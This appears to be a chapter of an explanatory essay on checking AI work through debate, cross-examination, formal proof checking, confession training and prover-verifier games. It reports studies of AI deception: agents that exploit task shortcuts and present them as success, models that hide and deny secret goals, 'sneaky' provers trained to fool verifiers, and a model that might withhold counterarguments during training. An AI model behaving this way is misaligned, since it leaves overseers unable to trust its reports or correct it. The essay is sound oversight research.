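*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one language model could reveal another's factual mistakes by questioning it. One model made a claim in answer to a trivia question. The examiner model then asked it related questions, could ask follow-ups after reading the replies, and judged whether the claim was correct. Exams averaged six or seven questions.

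The table shows results for ChatGPT as both examiner and author. The examiner questioned the author about each claim in three separate exams and rejected any claim that failed at least two. For comparison, the researchers also asked the author whether it was sure.

| Source of questions | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Share of claims rejected in cross-examination that were false |
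|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25% | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 81% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 76% | 82% |
| PopQA | 36% | 84% | 87% |

Cross-examination caught at least twice as many false claims as the direct question. The examiner's own knowledge may explain part of the improvement, because the examiner could reject a claim it recognized as false, whatever the author replied.

Whether follow-up questions helped is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report a large drop in performance when they removed them. With GPT-3 as both author and examiner, for example, a combined score for accuracy and coverage on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3. But a single exam with follow-ups scored 68.5, so the 78.0 may be due more to repeating the exam three times than to the follow-ups.

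The failures are consistent with the worry about shared mistakes. The researchers read 96 of the exams and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the author had also answered the supporting questions incorrectly. One author claimed that an octahedron, which has six corners, has eight. When the examiner asked how many corners there were, the author repeated eight and described how edges met at each one.

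The examiner did better on falsehoods that the researchers had told a model to produce, such as a claim that a town called Fontenay is in Antarctica. ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of these. Such falsehoods are easier to catch because they contradict the rest of what the model has learned, and the model answering the questions had not been told to defend them. The author could also see its earlier answers in these experiments, so an author set on defending a falsehood could have used them to stay consistent. Using isolated copies would prevent this.

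### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination could not solve the OpenAI team's next problem, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* as obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and supports this by claiming that there is none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which. If the debate continues into one half of the range, the dishonest debater splits that half again. After ten guesses, the honest debater has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having chosen the half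 that contains a particular factor every time.

Logic provides a general recipe. Suppose a debater wants to prove a false statement, F. The debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither side can settle, and then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Finding the flaw would require determining whether A is true, which neither debater can do. The debater can split each claim in the same way as often as necessary.

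Cross-examining copies of the dishonest debater does not help because the debater does not know which step is wrong. It has nothing to conceal about the flaw's location, so every copy can give the same answer about every step.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain why this kind of argument is suspicious. They were more worried about their physics puzzles. They believed that for every puzzle they had studied, someone could build an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one. Honest arguments could also be long, with dozens of claims that all had to be true. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

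They concluded that a debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. For debaters with limited computing power, the problems debate could theoretically settle shrank from the class NEXP to MA, which roughly covers arguments the debaters could write out in full for a checker.

### Prover-estimator debate

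In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover still divides a claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true instead of finding the false one. The prover then picks a claim it thinks the estimator got wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, and a human judges the last one directly. The prover earns points in each round for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, including inconsistencies between rounds.

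Suppose an argument has ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that one of the ten is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover cannot benefit from a flaw that it cannot locate, because it has to show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced. In the earlier debates, an argument was accepted unless the opponent found the mistake.

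This is a problem for honest provers, because a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all ten claims are true. The prover is then right about any claim it picks but gains only 0.1 points, and the gain shrinks as the number of claims grows. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that do not depend on every claim being right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a stability condition. Let ε be the largest chance that the answer to any one claim is changed. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is never more than

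ρ × ε.

An argument with a low ρ is robust. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion fails if one-sixth of all the studies are wrong, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. An adversary who picks that quarter at random gives each favorable study a 1 in 4 chance of being changed and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because an adversary can break it by changing one step at random.

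An honest prover can win against any estimator if a stable argument exists and the prover can correctly answer all of that argument's smaller claims. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with or without stability, using not much more compute than the prover. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even when they are correct. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that instability does not lead to false outputs, but a protocol that often gives no answer isn't very useful.

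The footbridge calculation is unstable because one wrong load figure makes the whole design unsafe. An honest author would have to support that figure with several separate kinds of evidence, such as current plans, crowd counts at similar sites and a second engineer's estimate. Mathematical proofs are also unstable, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use proof-checking software for them instead.

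The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. In the proof, every extra claim in a step multiplies the bound on the estimator's effort by about eight, so each step can have only a few claims. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an early version of the main theorem defined stability. The results are mathematical, and the researchers leave experiments with language models to future work.

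### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. The opponent can now either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate at once, or choose one of the smaller claims to examine next.

In their example, an AI author says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support an assumption, and that a majority would be enough. As with the drug studies, if the conclusion is false, an opponent who randomly picks one of the papers the author counts as support has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. Ten independent picks raise that chance to about 94%. If the author instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper could reverse the result, so the opponent can reject the argument as too sensitive.

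Checking a paper may require further rounds. With three such levels, the chance of reaching a false claim on each attempt falls to 1 in 64, and the opponent would need about 190 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching one. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 claims in a three-level argument with 99 claims at each step.

Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on the same problems. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people reach judgments.

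Both protocols rely on an opponent that tries to win and a human who judges the last claim correctly. Buhl and colleagues warn that a model might withhold good counterarguments during training so that training does not reinforce them, and that researchers cannot yet reliably rule this out. If both debaters were copies of such a model, both might fail to mention the stadium. A human judge who had seen only the old site brief would then approve the load figure.

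## How can a review reward sound work and not good answers?

A review rewards sound work when good answers alone cannot earn a pass. An examiner can use the answers only to decide what to inspect, or rely on a check that ignores the author's account. Developers of AI authors can also change what training rewards, or keep some examiners out of training. All of these designs have drawbacks, and most require a way to find out whether the work is right.

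### Letting the inspection decide

Suppose the footbridge engineer hesitates when the board asks about the crowd load. The board could lower her score, or it could get the current site plans. If the verdict depends only on the plans, a fluent answer can't get a weak bridge approved. But a fluent answer could still persuade the board to inspect something else, so the board should choose some inspections without relying on her answers.

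If one of the 31 items on the JPL agenda is flawed, a board that inspects eight at random has about a 26% chance of finding the flaw. If the board inspected only the eight items with the weakest-sounding answers, an honest engineer might lead it to the flaw, but a skilled deceiver could steer it away. If it chose the four items with the weakest-sounding answers and four at random from the other 27, it would still have a 4 in 27 chance, about 15%, of catching the deceiver.

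Programs suit this design because an examiner can run them. In the Finnish rainfall exercise, students wrote a program that averages daily rainfall figures, ignoring negative numbers. Suppose an author's program leaves ignored numbers out of the total but wrongly counts them as days. The examiner changes one line so that the program ignores numbers below 5 instead of below 0, and asks the author what it will now print for 10, 2 and 30.

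The changed program should ignore the 2 and print 20, the average of 10 and 30, but the fault makes it divide 40 by 3 and print 13.3. The examiner records the author's prediction before running the program. The table includes the results for a program without the fault.

| Author predicts | Program prints | What this shows about the author | What this shows about the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Predicted the code's behavior | No fault on this input |
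| 13.3 | 13.3 | Predicted the code's behavior | Faulty |
| 20 | 13.3 | Misunderstood the code | Faulty |
| 13.3 | 20 | Misunderstood the code | No fault on this input |

The examiner compares the prediction with the output to check whether the author understands the program, and compares the output with 20, the average the examiner worked out independently, to check whether the program is correct. An examiner who scored only predictions would give full marks to an author who correctly predicted that the program would output the wrong average.

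The original program makes the same mistake with negative numbers, which the examiner can confirm by running it on 10, −2 and 30. The course's tests might have missed this, since none of the four that Lehtinen and colleagues list specifically covers negative numbers.

The prediction is evidence of understanding only if the author cannot run the changed program first. Even then, success on familiar examples can mislead. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict the output of 684 short programs, each with one input from a published test and ten altered inputs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% on the published inputs to 80% on the altered ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

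GPT-5.2's predictions were correct on every altered input for 56% of the programs. If its mistakes had been spread at random, that figure would have been about 10%. The mistakes were concentrated in particular programs, so a few predictions about one program can show a good deal about how well a model understands it. However, the experiment did not test how well models defend their own code, because they were reading programs they had not written.

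Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a defense in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*. They gave three models 832 real software bugs to repair. In one task, each model also predicted which lines would run before and after its own repair. More accurate predictions generally went with successful repairs, but some models understood the program and still failed to fix it, while others misunderstood it and produced a repair that passed the tests.

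When the researchers examined 812 repairs by hand, they found faults in 72.7%, including some that had passed every available test. They also warn that a model can write a wrong repair and a new test that the repair passes. An examiner should therefore choose the tests, or at least work out the correct results independently.

The main drawback of inspecting the work is that it takes time and requires something to inspect. Nobody can try out a footbridge before it is built, so the board has to get the current site plans instead. In Madoff's case, the equivalent was to ask the clearing agency for his records.

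### When a computer can check the work

A computer can check some mathematical proofs without any explanation from the author. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to judge how well Alpöge or Claude could explain it.

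The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
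3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, including some by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the exported proof.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement of the hypothesis and was published 16 months before the proof appeared. This matters because an author who writes both the statement and the proof can make the statement easier to prove. An examiner can prevent this by setting the statement before the proof is written.

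People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

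A mistake that makes the Lean statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, which would do little harm because nobody could prove it. If the Lean version covered only cases where a, b and c are equal, a beginner could prove it, and the computer would rightly accept the proof of a trivial theorem.

Short formal statements are easy for an expert to read, but some depend on long definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The code may also prove less than the accompanying paper. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

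The checker can have bugs too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have been very effective at finding them. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including one with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Some people worried that an AI author might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to.

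Checking a proof by computer can take a lot of memory and processing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Understanding a computer-checked proof can take even more work. Alpöge released no human-readable paper, and he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

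Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks found no errors. He wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models, but as of November 22 it still relied on 13 numbered hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the theorem is true while few, if any, can explain why. In a defense, an examiner more often learns that the author understands the work, but not whether it is right.

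Most plans and designs have no such check because nobody can write "fit for its purpose" as a complete formal statement. Engineers could formally prove that the footbridge's girders will hold if the crowd load never exceeds 3 kilonewtons per square meter. The proof would be valid, but the stadium crowd would still overload the bridge. A computer can check what follows from the site brief, but a person has to find out whether the brief is current.

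### Rewarding honest accounts separately

When work is hard to check, its author may be the only one who knows about a flaw. An author who loses marks for every admission has a reason to keep quiet. The Bar-Ilan exam used separate graders for the code and the answers, but separate scores alone do not give an author a reason to admit a flaw. Training can provide that reason by rewarding an accurate account of the work even when the work is bad.

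*BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which AI agents had exploited a shortcut in a machine-learning task. In 291 of them (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut in its own writing but presented it as a successful strategy.

In OpenAI's confession training, published in December 2025, a model answers and then writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report separately and only for honesty, so an admission does not lower the reward for the answer. The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the report's reward. If the judge cannot tell a true report from a convincing false one, the model can earn that reward with a false report.

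The Chinese AI company DeepSeek combined the two rewards in one formula to train a model that proves theorems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate AI verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the author gives its own proof, and m the quality of the author's written assessment, each from 0 to 1. If the author follows the required format, then

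reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

The table shows the reward when the written assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Author's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An author with a bad proof does better by admitting that the proof is bad, but a good proof still earns much more. After training, the model typically identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete.

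The formula penalizes honesty when the verifier misses a flaw. If the verifier gives a flawed proof full marks, an author that admits the flaw gets 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect gets 1. The engineer hiding the stadium would have the same incentive to hide the flaw if the board had not seen the plans.

Shao and colleagues noticed that the verifier could also earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems it reported. They added a second AI checker to judge whether those problems were real. The second checker's average rating of the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs remained equally accurate.

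In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether honesty about small mistakes carries over to larger ones. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model longer tasks with a goal they told it to keep secret, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more.

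Before training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterward, its answers to a direct question showed almost perfectly whether it had one, scoring 0.98, where 1 means no missed goals and no false admissions. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The trained model still pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before, and it was no easier for an AI monitor to catch. Its admissions revealed what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. The results also depended on the wording of the questions, and the model denied more when the interview began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one. Because the researchers had written every secret goal into the model's instructions, the experiment does not show whether a model would admit to a goal it had picked up in training.

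Rewarding authors for truthful accounts of their work requires a judge that knows the truth in enough cases to recognize a false account. An author cannot admit a mistake it has not noticed. In about 41% of the *BAITBENCH* runs, the agent's writing neither identified a specific shortcut nor questioned its method, so a sincere account might have revealed nothing. Developers also have to let some authors admit to bad work without penalty, because discarding every author that confesses would select for authors that don't.

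### Training the examiner against deliberate deception

A developer can also make an examiner harder to fool by training it on deliberately misleading work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute.

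Each round of training had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, returned both models to their starting points, and began again.

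The verifier's training therefore included the kinds of deception that had fooled earlier verifiers. To test the result, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against verifiers from different rounds. The provers generally needed more training to fool later verifiers. Larger verifiers were harder to fool, and after the first round no attack fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within the time allowed.

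The game also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge with each round. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and more of them were correct. Training a prover only for correct answers instead made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them.

This clarity reduced the prover's accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. The game also made the sneaky prover skilled at deception. In a pilot study, people became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws.

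The relative size of the two models also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When they were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

Kim and Lee recovered the lost accuracy by dividing the prover's job between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, but training penalizes it for making a wrong answer convincing. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that the older method may have done badly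 partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a related method, "self-proving models", that is closer to a defense. A verifier questions the model about each answer, following rules that people wrote by hand. This is possible only where people can specify a reliable set of questions.

Prover-verifier games need many problems with known answers and several rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues tested only one fairly easy set of problems, and their prover wrote a single solution without answering questions. A verifier trained this way might get better at detecting a false step in the footbridge calculations, but the calculations alone would give it no information about the stadium.

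### Keeping some examiners in reserve

An author can learn to exploit any examiner that helps to train it. Developers can guard against this by reserving some examiners and questions for a final test, since tricks that work on one judge may not work on another. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, for example, the trained consultants were less consistently persuasive with a second judge than the debaters were.

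The reserve should include different kinds of questions, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in a test can improve scores on that test alone. For the footbridge, a reserve containing only load calculations with new numbers would not reveal an outdated site brief.

A held-out examiner loses value each time a developer uses its verdicts to make a choice, even if no author ever trains on them. Suppose every version of an AI author can answer 70% of all possible questions, and a developer gives each version a different random set of 50. If the developer tests 10 versions and keeps the highest scorer, that version will score about 80% on average, through luck alone. With 100 versions, the best score will average about 85%. On a fresh exam, the chosen version would average 70%.

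Reusing the same questions causes a more lasting problem. A developer who sees that an author failed a reserved question about crowd loads may add similar questions to its training. The reserved question then shapes the author almost as if it had been training material. Even if the examiner returns only verdicts, a developer could submit pairs of answers that differ only in length, learn that the examiner prefers long ones, and then select authors that write them.

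Kirchner and colleagues also tried replacing the examiner regularly. In this version, the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. Each time the prover's accuracy collapsed, the researchers trained a new verifier on the prover's correct and incorrect solutions. With later verifiers, the prover usually went through more training before its accuracy collapsed again. But later verifiers did not always resist other kinds of attack better, so an examiner that has learned to resist one author's tricks may still be vulnerable to another's. People also became no better at judging the prover's solutions, though this result came from another flawed pilot study.

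A reserved exam stays informative for longer if someone other than the developer runs it, reports only a pass or a failure, limits the number of attempts and retires questions after use. These rules also make the exam less useful for improving the author, because a failing result alone does not show what to fix. If the developer learns what went wrong and corrects it, the next version needs new questions and perhaps a new examiner.
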